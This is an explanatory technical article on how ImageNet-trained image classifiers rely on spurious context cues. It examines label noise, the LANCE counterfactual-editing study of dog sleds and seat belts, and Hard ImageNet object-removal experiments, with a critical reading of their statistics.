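# Spurious correlations in ImageNet-trained image classifiers

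## What is an ImageNet classifier, and what makes a correlation spurious?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a probability for each class in a fixed list, and an ImageNet classifier is one trained on the ImageNet photographs. When a classifier relies on something that merely tends to accompany an object, researchers say that it has learned a spurious correlation. For example, *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) found that an ImageNet classifier can recognise a dog sled behind a team of huskies but fail when the picture is edited to replace the huskies with schnauzers. The breed of the dogs does not determine whether a picture shows a dog sled, but dog sleds usually appear with huskies in the photographs, which are all the classifier had to learn from.

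### The photographs and their labels

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and a team at Princeton first presented in 2009. They sorted the photographs under nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. Most research on classifiers uses a smaller set, ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes, including about 120 breeds of dog. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers of an annual competition built it. They searched for each class name on image search engines and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to vote on whether each result showed the object. A photograph that passed the vote received that class as its only label. The set has 1,281,167 training photographs, or roughly 1,300 per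 class, plus 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing.

The workers who labeled ImageNet checked whether a proposed label matched a picture but were not asked to list what the picture contained. The label therefore usually comes from the search query and often does not name the most prominent object, as *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) points out. For that paper, seven trained annotators relabeled the whole validation set, marking every object from the 1,000 classes that stands out at first viewing. They found that 33.3% of the photographs deserved more than one label. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, a figure that includes the 3.8% of photographs with no object from any of the classes. The annotators did not examine the training set, so its error rate may differ.

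When an image has only one label, a sensible answer can count as a mistake. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) gives the example of a photograph labeled "ox" that also shows a barn and a fence, both of them ImageNet classes. Such missing labels explain up to 60% of model errors under the standard scoring. The labels also determine, rather arbitrarily, what counts as background. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) discusses a photograph from the class "tench", a freshwater fish, in which an angler poses with a catch. ImageNet-1k has no class for anglers, so the person is treated as context for the fish, although the photographer might well have called the person the subject.

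### From a photograph to a probability

A classifier passes the pixels of a photograph x through many layers of computation. The last layer before the answer holds a list of numbers, the features φ₁(x), φ₂(x) and so on. ResNet-50, the usual reference network in this field, has 2,048 of them. A high value means that the photograph contains a pattern to which that feature responds: a beak, perhaps, or a patch of red, or some mixture that has no everyday name. For every class k the network stores one weight per feature and a constant bₖ. The score of the class, which researchers call its logit, is then a weighted sum, here in the notation of Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*:

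fₖ(x) = wₖ₁φ₁(x) + wₖ₂φ₂(x) + … + bₖ

A function called the softmax turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ(x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / [exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f₁₀₀₀(x))]

Adding 3 to a class's logit multiplies the odds of that class against any other by e³, or about 20. Because the logit is a sum, the effect on the probability is the same whether a bird or a garden ornament contributes the 3.

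During training, a program feeds the network photographs from the training set, computes the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that number. It repeats this over many passes through the data. The network learns its features in the same process, and the number being minimised takes no account of which part of the picture the evidence came from. The standard softmax also has no option for "none of these", so even when a picture contains none of the 1,000 objects, the probabilities add up to one and some class ranks highest.

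Several families of model recur in the experiments:

- Convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50 and the newer ConvNeXt, apply the same small filters across the whole image.
- Vision transformers (ViT) cut the image into patches and process them as a sequence. DeiT is one variety.
- CLIP learned to match images with captions. It classifies by comparing a picture with the names of the classes, and so needs no training on ImageNet labels.
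- Adversarially trained models have undergone training to resist small deliberate changes to an image. They are less accurate, but people can interpret their features more easily.
- Multimodal language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, take in images as well as text and answer in words.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test photographs for which the classifier's most probable class matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among the five most probable classes. The competition's organisers allowed five guesses because a photograph may contain several objects, but the label names only one. However, an answer can also count as correct when the classifier's first guess is simply a mistake, and *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) presents evidence that top-5 accuracy may overstate performance even on photographs with several objects.

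Volkov and colleagues measured a top-1 accuracy of 91.3% for EVA-02, a leading vision transformer, and 72.5% for GPT-5.4 on the validation photographs that contain at least one ImageNet object. When they scored the same answers against their corrected labels, GPT-5.4 gained five points and EVA-02 gained almost nothing. On the 2,763 photographs for which the annotators found a single correct label that differed from the original, GPT-5.4 did better, with 46% right against EVA-02's 36%. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* also reports that models often predict the official label even where annotators consider another object in the picture more salient. Most likely, training on ImageNet teaches a network both what the objects look like and which kinds of photograph the search engines and workers assigned to each label.

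### Why the usual test cannot show which evidence a classifier used

The validation and test photographs were deliberately collected by the same procedure as the training photographs, to allow a fair check on whether a network has merely memorised its examples. As a result, whatever accompanied an object in training also accompanies it in testing.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the consequence with a toy problem. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the shapes were placed elsewhere it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned the positions. At least three rules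 fit the original pictures. The network could classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. More pictures of the same kind cannot distinguish these rules, because all three give the same answer on every one. An out-of-distribution test can, because it uses images that differ systematically from the training images. Moving the shapes shows whether the network relies on position, and varying their size shows whether it relies on the number of white pixels.

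The hummingbird class in ImageNet-1k is a similar case. Neuhaus and colleagues checked its training photographs and found a bird feeder visible in 15% of them and part of a feeder in another 15%. No other class in the training set contains hummingbird feeders, so a feeder in this data always indicates a hummingbird, though most hummingbird photographs don't show one. If the validation set has the same proportions, seven or eight of its 50 hummingbird photographs show a whole feeder, and a network that labels any image containing a feeder "hummingbird" classifies all of them correctly. Relying on feeders doesn't lower the network's accuracy, and may raise it when the bird is small or blurred.

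### Correlated, spurious and harmful features

In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if neither causes the other and the link comes from chance or from some third factor. Machine-learning researchers seldom use the word so strictly. Bell and Wang read 287 papers on the subject and found that only 12 relied on a causal definition. The most common objection to a correlation was that it fails to hold on new data (126 papers). Others were that it is irrelevant to the task (104), that it does harm (80), and that a person would not use it (53). Many papers raised more than one objection. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, gives a formal definition in which the spurious attribute is "non-predictive" of the class. The feeder predicts the label perfectly across the training set, so "non-predictive" must refer to some wider range of pictures, which someone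 has to choose.

For ImageNet, it is more practical to define spurious features in relation to the object itself. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) define core features as visual features that are always part of the object, and spurious features as those that are likely to appear with it but are not part of it. For a hummingbird, the beak is a core feature and a feeder is a spurious one. The wording of the definition affected how workers sorted the features. They were first told that a feature was spurious if it could be removed without changing the label, so they marked a dog's limbs as spurious, because a dog is still recognisable without visible limbs. Singla and Feizi then changed the instruction to ask whether the feature was part of the object. Some cases remain borderline under this wording, such as the dog sled, where dogs are arguably part of the concept but huskies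 in particular are not.

Neuhaus and colleagues include the classifier in the definition. Let Cₖ be the set of all images containing an object of class k, and let S be the set of all images containing some accompanying feature s. The definitions below use "hummingbird" as k and the feeder as s.

- The feature is *correlated* with the class if it often occurs together with the object but also occurs without it. In terms of sets, both Cₖ ∩ S (hummingbirds at feeders) and S \ Cₖ (feeders with no hummingbird) contain images.
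- It is *spurious* if, in addition, the classifier has picked it up as evidence for the class.
- It is *harmful* if it is enough on its own, so that the classifier answers "hummingbird" for images in S \ Cₖ.

Correlation is a property of the pictures, while "spurious" and "harmful" describe a particular classifier, so the feeder could be spurious for one network and not for another trained on the same data. "Harmful" is a technical term here and does not imply that anyone is harmed. Neuhaus and colleagues accept that a spurious feature need not be a fault, since people also use context to become more confident of what they are looking at. Their scheme assumes that each image either contains the object or does not, and it sets aside pictures with several valid labels, which make up a third of the validation set by Volkov and colleagues' count.

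A harmful feature can cause two kinds of error. In the first, the image shows nothing from the 1,000 classes, but the classifier confidently assigns it one because the feature is present. For example, it may label an empty bird feeder "hummingbird". Bird feeders are not among the classes, so no label would have been correct, but the network should have spread its probability across many classes instead of giving "hummingbird" a high one. In the second kind of error, a correct label is available and the classifier chooses a different one. Neuhaus and colleagues show photographs of bees on a feeder that several networks label "hummingbird", although "bee" is one of the classes. Similarly, jets of water appear in the classes "fireboat" and "fountain" but more often with fireboats, and networks label many fountains as fireboats.

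### Sufficient cues and needed cues

"Reliance on a spurious feature" often refers to two different findings, neither of which implies the other. A cue is *sufficient* if the classifier still predicts the object's class when the cue is present without the object, as with the empty feeder. A cue is *needed* if the classifier stops predicting that class when the cue changes but the object remains, as with the sled whose huskies became schnauzers.

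Whether a feature is sufficient or necessary depends on the contributions to the weighted sum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "hummingbird" needs a logit above 10 to beat its closest rival. If the bird contributes 12 and the feeder 11, either is enough alone, so the feeder is sufficient but not necessary. If the bird contributes 7 and the feeder 5, the network needs both, and neither is sufficient. If the bird contributes 12 and the feeder 2, the feeder is still a spurious feature by the definition above, but it doesn't change the network's answer in either kind of test. Most hummingbird photographs in the training set show no feeder, so a network that needed one would get most of the class wrong. Tests of such a rare cue should therefore look for sufficiency.

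To show that a cue is sufficient, a researcher needs pictures that contain it and lack the object. One way to get them is ablation, which means covering or removing the object in an existing photograph. Neuhaus and colleagues note that a mask cut to the object's outline still shows its shape, and that a rectangular mask can hide much of the scene. They looked instead for real photographs that show the cue without the object. A few such photographs establish that the cue can be sufficient, but measuring how often it is requires photographs chosen without regard to whether the classifier gets them wrong.

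Showing that a classifier needs a cue requires removing the cue while keeping the object. Prabhu and colleagues do this with counterfactual images, copies in which an image generator changes one thing and preserves the rest as far as it can. Singla and Feizi add noise to the region of the cue. Both methods may alter more than the cue, so they need a control, such as a copy passed through the same generator with no change requested. A prediction can fail because removing the cue lowered the logit of the correct class, or because the cue's replacement raised the logit of another class. For example, schnauzers are ImageNet classes, so replacing the usual dogs in a dogsled image with schnauzers may raise the logit of a dog breed without changing that of the sled. The top-1 answer would change in both cases, so distinguishing them requires comparing the logits before and after the edit.

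## What happens when the sled dogs or the vehicle around a seat belt are changed?

The dog-sled example comes from LANCE (Language-guided Counterfactual Images), which Prabhu and colleagues at Georgia Tech developed in 2023 to find a classifier's weak points automatically. They wanted to change almost anything in a test photograph, including things nobody had listed beforehand, and leave the rest alone. Changing one word in a sentence is much easier than changing one object in a photograph, so LANCE edits a caption first and then edits the photograph to match.

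They tested the method on 50 validation photographs from each of 15 classes. The classes come from Hard ImageNet, a benchmark of classes for which classifiers rely heavily on context, so the results do not describe ImageNet as a whole.

### How LANCE edits a photograph

The method has five steps:

1. BLIP-2, a captioning model, describes the photograph in at least 20 words. For one dog-sled picture it mentioned huskies, a sled, a snowy field and people in the background.
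2. A language model rewrites one element of the caption. This can be the subject, the object, the background (including the weather), an adjective, or the "domain", meaning whether the picture is a photo, a painting, a sketch and so on. The model is a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B that Prabhu and colleagues fine-tuned on about 600 example edits, which they had generated with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 turbo.
3. A filter discards any caption in which the new words are too close in meaning to the class name, since such an edit might replace the sled itself. It also discards edits that barely change the meaning.
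4. The image generator Stable Diffusion edits the photograph. It normally turns random noise into a picture step by step, guided by a text. Here it first works backwards from the photograph to a starting point from which it can reproduce that photograph. It then runs forwards with the new caption, while reusing part of the original's internal layout so that the rest of the scene stays in place.
5. A second filter uses CLIP to compare the pictures with the captions. It keeps an edited picture only if the image has changed in roughly the same direction as the text and now fits the new caption better than the old one.

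The researchers checked 500 of the caption edits by hand and found that 89% made the requested kind of change. The final test set contains 781 edited pictures.

They then ran classifiers on the original and edited pictures and calculated two measures. Let T be the set of originals, T′ the set of edited pictures, y the label and M the classifier. The term acc@k equals 1 if the label is among the classifier's k most probable classes, and 0 otherwise. The change in accuracy is

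Δacc@k = (1/|T′|) Σ acc@k(M(x′), y) − (1/|T|) Σ acc@k(M(x), y)

where the first sum runs over the edited pictures x′ and the second over the originals x. A negative value means that accuracy fell. The change in confidence for a single pair of pictures is

Δp = |p(y|x) − p(y|x′)|

The second measure compares each edited picture with its original and detects changes too small to alter the classifier's answer. But because it takes the absolute value, a rise in confidence counts as much as a fall. A high average Δp therefore shows that the classifier is sensitive to an edit, but not necessarily that the edit made it perform worse.

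### Accuracy fell by four to eight points

Prabhu and colleagues tested four models. For one comparison, they passed each photograph through the image generator without asking for a change. For another, they replaced a random word in the caption instead of using the fine-tuned language model. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
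| Originals | 79.86 | 85.42 | 85.42 | 56.25 |
| Reconstructions, no edit | 79.86 | 85.42 | 85.24 | 55.90 |
| Random word edits | 78.81 | 81.91 | 85.79 | 50.13 |
| LANCE edits | 74.01 | 79.00 | 81.18 | 48.27 |

The classifiers were almost as accurate on the reconstructions as on the original photographs, so passing a photograph through the generator doesn't by itself lower accuracy much. But the reconstructions wouldn't contain any flaws that appear only when the generator has to draw something new. The Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of images differ statistically (zero means no difference), was 13.6 for the reconstructions and 55.4 for the LANCE edits.

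The random edits, with a score of 51.6, are a better control in this respect. They account for about three quarters of CLIP's fall and more than half of ViT-B's, but less than a fifth of ResNet-50's and none of ConvNeXt's. Random edits lowered the top-5 accuracy of both ResNet-50 and CLIP slightly more than LANCE edits did. A random edit can also change something that usually accompanies the object, so these losses are not all due to poor image quality.

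Some of the fall may also come from edits that removed the object or turned it into something else. Fifteen people outside the project rated a sample of 50 edited pictures and found the original label still plausible in 95% of cases. If the label is wrong for the other 5%, and ResNet-50 would otherwise have classified 80% of those correctly, wrong labels account for four points of its fall of just under six. The same calculation for ConvNeXt gives 4.3 points, which is its entire fall. These are rough upper estimates, because the sample was small and the raters did not judge the originals. Some originals also have wrong labels, and these lower average accuracy both before and after the edit.

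The two averages also cover different mixes of classes. The originals were meant to have 50 pictures per class, but LANCE produced 125 edited pictures for "swimming cap", 92 for "horizontal bar", 35 for "dogsled" and 14 for "space bar". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier labels 50% of swimming caps and 85% of everything else correctly, and that the edits have no effect. Its average would still fall from 82.7% to 79.4%, because swimming caps went from a fifteenth of the pictures to about a sixth. Prabhu and colleagues do report that the edited swimming caps were among the hardest pictures for all the models. Comparing each edited picture with its own original would have avoided this problem for accuracy, as it does for Δp.

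The number of originals is uncertain. Fifteen classes with 50 photographs each make 750, but 56.25% of 750 is 421.9, which is not a whole number. Every accuracy for the originals corresponds to a whole number out of 576, so the comparison probably left out some photographs. With 576 originals and 781 edited pictures, the difference between two averages has a standard error of two to three points, even if we generously assume that pictures edited from the same photograph are independent. ConvNeXt's fall is only about twice its standard error. The other three falls are statistically more secure, but the problems with labels and class mix apply to them too.

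Background edits changed the models' confidence most, followed by domain edits. Raters found the labels plausible for 93% of these two kinds of edit, the lowest share, compared with 99% for adjective edits. They also gave background edits the lowest score for matching the caption (3.3 out of 5), because the generator sometimes changed the wrong part of the picture. Some of the apparent sensitivity to backgrounds may therefore come from poor edits.

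### The individual cases

The published examples are more informative than the averages because they include the classifier's top predictions before and after each edit. The examples below are all for ResNet-50.

| Edit | Label | Probability before | Probability after | Top answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies to schnauzers | dogsled | 53% | under 0.3% | standard schnauzer |
| Huskies to malamutes | dogsled | 53% | 6% | malamute |
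| Dogs to Samoyeds | dogsled | 81% | 1% | Samoyed |
| Dog to Samoyed, another picture | dogsled | 81% | 37% | dogsled |
| Dogs to malamutes | dogsled | 81% | 40% | dogsled |
| Woods to misty woods | dogsled | 17% | under 3% | toy terrier |
| Car to bus, boy with teddy bear | seat belt | 97% | 52% | seat belt |
| Car to bus, woman | seat belt | 96% | 20% | seat belt |
| Car to bus, boy in sunglasses | seat belt | 57% | 20% | sunglass |
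| Seat belt to gold seat belt | seat belt | 97% | 6% | buckle |
| Leaves to orange leaves | howler monkey | 99% | 23% | spider monkey |
| Green leaves to snow-covered leaves | howler monkey | 98% | 94% | howler monkey |

Swapping in Malamutes or Samoyeds could lower the score for "dogsled" surprisingly far, given that they are sled dogs too, but "dogsled" was still the top answer in two of the four examples with these breeds. Other edits in the paper made hardly any difference. ResNet-50 gave "dogsled" about 99% for both a photo of a man on a sled and a drawing of the same scene, and replacing men with women had almost no effect on "snorkel".

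The mist example doesn't fully support the paper's claim that the model can no longer recognise a dog sled in misty weather. ResNet-50 hadn't recognised one in the clear picture either, where its top answer was "Eskimo dog" and "dogsled" came second with 17%. The caption generated for this picture describes a woman in a red jacket pulling two dogs on a leash but doesn't mention a sled, so the filter that protects the class name in a caption couldn't protect the sled.

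Some of the printed numbers are also unreliable, though the general pattern is probably right. The probabilities for the schnauzer picture add up to 114%, apparently because the figure for "giant schnauzer" repeats one from the original picture. Two dog-sled pictures with different captions have identical predictions to two decimal places, and so do two different edits of a howler monkey.

#### Why the seat-belt case differs from the dog-sled case

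The published predictions allow a partial check on whether an edit lowered the correct class's logit or raised a rival's, because the log of the ratio of two classes' probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

When malamutes replaced the huskies, the "dogsled" logit fell by 4.3 relative to "malamute", but by only 0.5 relative to "Eskimo dog" and 1.1 relative to "Siberian husky". "Malamute" overtook all three. The new dogs may have mainly added evidence for "malamute", or removing the huskies may have lowered the logits for "dogsled" and the two husky classes together. Probabilities determine only the differences between logits, so they can't show which happened.

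The seat-belt pictures gave a different result. When the car in the picture of the woman was changed to a bus, "seat belt" remained first with 20%, followed by "hair spray" with 7% and "crossword puzzle" with 3%. Almost two thirds of the probability was spread over classes outside the top five. The "seat belt" logit fell by about 5.6 relative to "hair spray", which has nothing to do with vehicles, so the network seems to have lost evidence for the seat belt itself. This makes the car interior a better candidate for a spurious feature than the huskies, even though "seat belt" remained the top answer in two of the three bus examples and the sled class often lost first place.

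The weak point is the generator, which also learned from photographs. Seat belts are less common in pictures of buses, so it may have drawn the belt less clearly when asked for a bus. Prabhu and colleagues found this kind of side effect when they changed "woman" to "middle-aged woman" in a picture from the class "miniskirt". The generator also changed the clothes, and ResNet-50's confidence in the class fell from 99% to 9%. They describe the change from car to bus as barely perceptible, so a small loss of detail in the belt might be just as hard to see.

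The choice of examples also exaggerates the effect. To find patterns across a whole class, Prabhu and colleagues grouped similar edits into five clusters and displayed those with the highest average Δp. The average fall for changing a car to a bus was 31 percentage points, but the falls in the three examples shown were 37, 45 and 76. With only 50 edited seat-belt pictures, a cluster contained about ten on average if each class was clustered separately. The highest average among several small clusters tends to be higher than the same kind of edit would produce in a larger sample.

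Prabhu and colleagues followed up one edit, turning photos into paintings, across all 15 classes. ResNet-50's accuracy fell for 14 of them, by up to 22 points, and rose slightly for "baseball player". They do not report a similar test of changing the dog breed or vehicle on a larger set of pictures.

### Several correct answers in one picture

ResNet-50 classified a picture of schnauzers pulling a sled as "standard schnauzer", which LANCE counts as an error because the photograph's only label is "dogsled", even though the picture does show schnauzers. The original pictures are similarly ambiguous. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* lists a group of six husky-like classes that includes both "Eskimo dog" and "Siberian husky", so nearly any picture of a working dog sled has at least two defensible labels.

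The same applies to other cases in the table. A seat belt has a buckle, so "buckle" is a reasonable label for the gold seat belt. The boy on the bus was wearing sunglasses. "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" are separate ImageNet classes, and ResNet-50 gave them 42% and 41% in one original photograph of a man in sunglasses, so which one ranks first doesn't show what the network recognised. "Space bar", another of the 15 classes, is always part of a keyboard, and keyboards have separate classes.

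The raters' figure of 95% doesn't address this problem. They judged whether the original label was still plausible, but they weren't asked about the classifier's new answer, which could also be plausible for the same picture.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) were the first to relabel the full validation set to address this, in *Are we done with ImageNet?*. They collected candidate labels from six models, chosen from a pool of 19. If all six agreed with the original label, they kept that label. For each of the remaining 24,889 photographs, five people saw up to eight candidate labels at a time and judged whether each object was present. A statistical model combined their votes, giving more weight to the more reliable raters. Under the new scoring, an answer is correct if it matches any accepted label. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.1% to 82.9%, though the new figure excludes 3,163 photographs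 for which the raters accepted no label.

Beyer and colleagues' most useful result for the dog sleds is that two strong models had evidently learned which of an image's correct labels tends to be the official one. For example, most photographs labeled "desktop computer" also show a monitor and a keyboard, which are both ImageNet classes. They calculated that a perfect observer who picked one of the correct labels at random would match the official label about 30% of the time, but the two models matched it 71% of the time.

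The huskies may work as a cue of this kind. A photograph of huskies in harness on snow probably came from a search for "dogsled", whereas a photograph of schnauzers almost certainly came from a search for a schnauzer breed. A network trained to predict the official label should therefore answer "dogsled" in the first case and "schnauzer" in the second, even if it detects the sled equally well in both. Prabhu and colleagues similarly suggest that few schnauzers pulled sleds in the training photographs, though they did not count them. If so, the breed affects which object the network names, and changing it may be a poor test of whether the network can detect the sled.

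That reading doesn't fit every example. In another edit, Prabhu and colleagues replaced the huskies with labradoodles, which have no ImageNet class. ResNet-50's top answer was "Irish terrier", which is neither the sled nor the right breed. With orange leaves in the background, it mistook a howler monkey for a spider monkey. For a boy hanging from a metal playground bar, it gave "horizontal bar" 68% without snow and 14% with snow, where its top answer was "ski". If the generator didn't change the monkey or add skis, these answers are wrong even if an image can have several correct labels.

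Later relabeling efforts found that images with multiple labels are common, but their estimates vary. Volkov and colleagues put the share at 33.3% for the validation set, above earlier estimates of 11% to 21.6%, and attribute the difference to their annotators' more exhaustive search for objects. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports roughly 40% for a selection of 625 classes. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) reports about 16% for the original validation set, using the labels of Beyer and colleagues, and about 48% for ImageNetV2, a newer test set built to imitate it. Different annotation methods may explain part of that gap. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) also notes groups of duplicate images in which each copy has a different label.

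A panel of reviewers examined models' apparent mistakes for *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) and found that some were correct identifications of another object in the photograph, as with the ox and the barn. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) summarises related work in which nearly half of the apparent errors were valid alternative labels and about 40% were errors that a person could easily spot. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* found that models' accuracy, measured against the official labels, was more than 10% lower on photographs with several objects.

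Hard ImageNet takes its photographs and labels from ImageNet, and Volkov and colleagues list it among the benchmarks that inherit ImageNet's label problems. LANCE can add to these problems when it changes the subject or object of a caption, because the edit can introduce a new ImageNet class or make one already present more prominent. The edited pictures may then have more correct answers than the originals, but the scoring still accepts only one. As far as the relabeling studies show, nobody has published LANCE's results scored with all valid labels accepted, so it is unclear how much of the drop in accuracy would remain. The drop would probably shrink most for edits that replace one dog breed with another.

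### The press account

Georgia Tech's July 2023 news item *Stress Test Method Detects When Object Recognition Models are Using Shortcuts* reports that the models "almost exclusively associated dog sleds with Huskies". It also reports that performance dropped when the researchers moved seat belts from cars to buses, which "suggested the models thought seat belts were exclusive to cars".

Both statements go further than the published evidence. The detailed dog-sled and seat-belt predictions are for one model, ResNet-50, which still ranked "dogsled" first in one picture with a Samoyed and another with malamutes, and "seat belt" first in two of the three bus pictures. The original dog-sled photographs can't show an exclusive association either, because a network could recognise all of them without needing the huskies. Prabhu and colleagues warn that some of their examples, including the mist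 and the gold buckle, are insights about single images, and that establishing a systematic bias would take more images from the same class. They do not attach this warning to the dog breeds or to the change from car to bus, which they present as patterns for a whole class.

In the news item, Prabhu argues that there is "no reason" for a model to rely on the type of vehicle to tell whether a seat belt is present. That is true if the task is to find seat belts, but less clear if the task is to guess the one label a photograph received, because a car interior makes the label "seat belt" more likely when the belt is small or partly hidden.

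### Checking edited pictures against real ones

LANCE's results depend on whether a classifier reacts to an edited picture as it would to a real photograph of the same scene. Prabhu and colleagues asked people to rate the pictures' realism, and the average was 4.2 out of 5. They did not collect real photographs of schnauzers pulling sleds or of people wearing seat belts on buses, and no later study appears to have repeated these two cases with real pictures.

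Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in medical imaging. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, they trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from one make of scanner. They used a generator to make existing X-rays look as if they came from another make, and measured how much the networks' performance changed. They then measured the change on real X-rays from the other scanner, matched for the patients' ages and the share with pneumonia. Across 18 pairs of measurements, the changes on generated and real images had a correlation of 0.93. The best of the simpler tests, which sharpened the images, reached 0.30.

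The match was weaker for mammograms, with a correlation of 0.69. The generated images nearly always predicted the direction of the change correctly but underestimated its size. The measurements are also not fully independent, since many share the same network design and test images.

These results show that edited images can predict how a classifier behaves on real ones, but the conditions were more favourable than LANCE's. Stammel and colleagues changed one well-defined property, and their generator was trained on real images from both kinds of scanner. LANCE used Stable Diffusion to make edits from free text, which sometimes described combinations that are rare in photographs. If the model's training data included few schnauzers in harness, the scene it generates may differ from a real one in ways that affect a classifier but that human raters don't notice.

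## Do classifiers still name an object after it is removed?

Another test reverses LANCE's approach by removing the object and keeping its surroundings. It needs only an outline marking which pixels to cover, not an image generator. If a classifier still labels a picture "dogsled" when the sled is gone, the rest of the picture is enough to produce that label. *Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) ran this test on the 15 classes that LANCE later used. An ordinary vision transformer still named the missing object in more than half of the pictures.

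### Choosing the classes and drawing the outlines

The researchers chose the classes using their earlier study, *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022), which labeled features of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as core or spurious. For each of the 1,000 classes, they took the five features that contribute most to the logit, measured by average value times weight. Five people looked at the photographs to which each feature responded most strongly, with the responsible region highlighted, and voted on whether the feature detected the object (core) or something else (spurious). They judged 87.4% of the 5,000 class-feature pairs to be core. In 342 classes at least one of the five features was spurious, and in 15 all five were.

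Those 15 classes are dogsled, seat belt, ski, snorkel, swimming cap, sunglasses, howler monkey, balance beam, horizontal bar, hockey puck, volleyball, baseball player, miniskirt, patio and space bar. For "dogsled", three of the features responded to dogs and two to trees, and none responded mainly to the sled.

This selection covers only five of one network's 2,048 features, so a feature for sleds could still rank sixth. The network may also be unusual, because *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) found that adversarial training makes ResNets more sensitive to the background relative to the object. The ablation experiment therefore used a ResNet-50 and a small DeiT of about the same size, both with standard training.

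Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk drew the outlines for 19,097 training photographs and 750 validation photographs. To qualify, a worker had to outline one object from each class and reach an intersection over union of at least 0.65 with the correct outline. This measure is the area that two outlines share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Five workers outlined each validation photograph, and a pixel counted as part of the object if most of them included it. The individual outlines usually agreed well with the final one, but a few barely overlapped it.

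### Three ways of removing the object

Moayeri and colleagues made three altered copies of each validation photograph:

- In the first, they turned the object's own pixels grey.
- In the second, they turned the whole rectangle around the object grey, which also hides its shape.
- In the third, they filled that rectangle with a neighbouring piece of the same photograph, repeated if necessary.

They tested each network in its original form, with 1,000 possible answers, and again after retraining its last layer to choose among only the 15 classes. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy in percent, counting an answer as correct if it names the removed object's class.

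| Pictures | DeiT | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 96.79 | 94.25 |
| Object grey | 84.22 | 75.94 |
| Rectangle grey | 80.48 | 69.39 |
| Rectangle filled with neighbouring image | 81.15 | 67.38 |

Random guessing would give 6.7% accuracy, but having only 15 possible answers makes the task easy even without the object. When the space bar is removed, the picture still shows a keyboard, and "space bar" is the only one of the 15 classes related to keyboards. Even a network that had learned exactly what a space bar looks like could reasonably choose it.

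The original networks could have chosen better classes for the altered pictures, such as those for keyboards and breeds of sled dog. The original DeiT still gave the missing object's class more than 50% of the time under all three ablations. Two other transformers, Swin and ConViT, gave the object's class for about 80% of the intact pictures and 56–61% of the altered ones. Two convolutional networks fell further, DenseNet-161 from 58% to 30–37% and VGG16 from 72% to 41–47%.

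For comparison, Moayeri and colleagues used RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet photographs with object outlines that Moayeri, Pope and colleagues had collected. It combines 20 ImageNet classes into ten everyday categories, such as bird, car and ship. When the networks had to name the original ImageNet classes, removing the object reduced accuracy to 17–30% for Swin and ConViT and to 3–8% for the two convolutional networks. The retrained networks also kept much more of their accuracy on Hard ImageNet than on RIVAL10, although chance accuracy is higher on RIVAL10, at 10%.

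Because a standard classifier always outputs some class, Moayeri and colleagues also measured the average probability of the original class. After the object was removed, this probability fell much less for Hard ImageNet than for RIVAL10, so the networks were not just choosing the most likely of many unlikely classes.

The results show that the surroundings are often enough for a network to name the object, but not that networks make no use of the object itself. A network could give the same answers after the object is removed even if the object was its strongest evidence, as with the invented network for which either the hummingbird or the feeder was enough. Removing the object also lowered the retrained ResNet-50's accuracy by between 18 and 27 points, though the grey patches themselves may have caused some of the drop.

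### Objections to covering an object

#### The outline may remain

A grey shape on a face still looks like a pair of sunglasses. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe this problem in terms of mutual information, written I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels and x′ the picture after removal. Then

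I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information about the class in the altered picture. The first term on the right is the information about the class in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which the experimenter wants to measure. The second is the information about the class that leaks through the mask's shape and position. The third offsets this leak, but it is zero if the mask can be recovered exactly from the picture, as with a patch of uniform grey.

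Rong and colleagues were concerned with networks retrained on masked pictures, which can learn to link a mask's shape to a class. The networks in Hard ImageNet had no such training, so a grey silhouette could help them only if it resembled the object. The three ablations give a rough measure of the silhouette's effect. Replacing it with a grey rectangle lowered accuracy by a further 3.7 points for DeiT and 6.6 for ResNet-50, though part of this loss may occur because the rectangle also covers more of the surroundings.

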